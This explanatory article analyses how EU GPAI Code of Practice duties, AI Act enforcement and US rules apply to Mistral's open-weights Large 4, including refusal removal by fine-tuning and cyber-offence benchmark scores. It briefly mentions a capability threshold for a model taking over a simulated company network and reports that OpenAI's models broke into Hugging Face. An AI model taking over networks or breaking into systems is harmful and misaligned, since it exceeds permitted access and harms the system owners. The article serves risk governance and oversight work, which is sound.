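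The developer then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must define its limits in advance, partly in terms of capabilities, and allow a safety margin. For example, it might set a limit at the point where a retrained model can take over a simulated company network without human help. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead. One weakness of this system is that each company proposes its own limits, so even a reckless developer could follow its written rules.

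The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, including against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. This is difficult for open weights, so a developer has to rely mainly on evidence that even a modified copy can't do too much harm. The Code's examples of safeguards include giving vetted users access first and delaying the public download. Mistral's three-week preview fits that description, but a delay reduces risk only if the developer is prepared to act on what it learns during that time.

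Signatories set out their general approach in a *safety framework* and apply it to a particular model in a *model report*. They send the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The framework must also show who in the company is responsible for the risks. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and notes that the people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

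Mistral is not known to have published a safety framework or model report covering Large 4. Such documents may still exist, since the Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral may have sent the full documents to the AI Office in confidence, but then neither the public nor security teams deciding whether to adopt the model can use them to judge the release.

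### Reporting an attack

A cyberattack carried out with Large 4 could count as a serious incident if it led, even indirectly, to a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Code, the developer must file a first report within two days of learning that the model was involved in such a disruption, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. The developer can add missing details in later reports.

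When an attacker uses a self-hosted copy, these deadlines are little help unless a victim, an investigator or the press tells Mistral about the attack. Mistral could make reporting easier by giving investigators a dedicated contact and helping them compare suspicious text with Large 4's output.

### Models that resemble ones already judged safe

The Code requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer may not need outside evaluators. This comparison differs in an important way from the one in the similar argument that Large 4 adds little risk because attackers already had GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

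The Code requires the reference model to be acceptably safe, whereas a developer making a marginal-risk argument can use any available model as the baseline, however dangerous. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about it to make the comparison, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

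The leading Chinese models came out in 2026, so their developers would need to have completed the full assessment, and none is known to have done so. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly helped malicious users, which would also count against using that model as the reference.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different risks. Stanciuc reports that the released Large 4 scores 79% on CyberGym-E2E, down from 82% for the preview. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also scores 79%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76% and GLM-5.3 29%. Large 4 would therefore fail a comparison with GLM-5.3 on this test even if GLM-5.3 qualified as a reference. Mistral could use one of its own earlier models as the reference, but it would have to show that Large 4 was no better at cyber offence, and that seems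 unlikely to be true after so much security training.

The Code does accept an argument based on marginal risk in one place. Signatories don't have to protect a model's weights against theft if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little. The duty to protect the weights also ends when the developer publishes them. But the developer must still decide whether publishing them is acceptably safe.

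### What firms that modify the model must do

A company that downloads Large 4 and fine-tunes it usually doesn't take on Mistral's duties. The Commission considers the company the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

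Mistral hasn't published that figure. If the company making the change can't estimate it either, the guidelines supply a substitute, which depends on whether the original model has systemic risk:

| Status of the original model | Threshold for the modification | Equivalent training of Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | about 11 trillion tokens |
| No systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 operations | about 113 billion tokens |

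A bank that trained Large 4 on 10 billion tokens of its own code would use about 2.9 × 10^21 operations and stay well below both thresholds. A company using 200 billion tokens would exceed one threshold but not the other, so it would need to know how Large 4 is classified.

A company that does become a provider has to document its changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too. The company must then notify the Commission, assess the new version and meet the other systemic-risk duties.

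Removing the refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning would fall far below either threshold. The compute test is only indicative, however, and removing the refusals could significantly change the risk, so the Commission might still treat a company that published such a copy as its provider. A criminal group is unlikely to notify anyone, so whether Mistral must plan for such copies matters more. The Commission writes that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third threshold will change the risk. This suggests that Mistral's own assessment should cover smaller modifications, especially one as predictable as removing refusals.

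### What the Commission can do once the weights are public

Mistral has not named the "state authorities" that tested the preview. The AI Office could have been among them, but there is no public evidence that it was. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, so it had the power to examine Large 4 during the preview.

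The AI Office had already started enforcing the rules by then. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with additional ones for providers of systemic-risk models. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. No similar inquiry into Large 4 is publicly known.

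Because Large 4 is openly released, the Commission's evaluators can download it, remove its refusals and test the result without asking Mistral for access. They would still need Mistral's records to learn how the company trained the model, what it found during the preview and why it decided to release the model.

The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market. Mistral could take down Large 4's official download page, stop selling access to the model and tighten the filters on its own service. But copies already downloaded would remain, so an order to withdraw the model would mainly affect legitimate customers who rely on Mistral.

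Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a developer whose turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can take a signatory's compliance with the Code into account when it sets the amount. The prospect of a fine gives a developer a reason to do the assessment properly before its next release, though a fine wouldn't undo a release already made.

Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act. 高 describes new channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on a model and think its developer has broken the rules. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

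### American rules

US federal law has no equivalent classification that would have stopped Mistral from publishing Large 4. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order that led to the NTIA's study of open models, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open weights. An export rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

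The June 2026 directive against Anthropic shows that the American government can still restrict foreigners' access to a closed model at short notice. With Large 4, American officials could press Mistral or Hugging Face, an American company, but they would face the same problem as the Commission with existing copies.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish information about their safety measures, whether or not the weights are open. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. To reach that, Mistral would have had to train Large 4 on about 340 trillion tokens, which would take its whole cluster about ten months at 40% utilisation, so the law probably doesn't cover the model.
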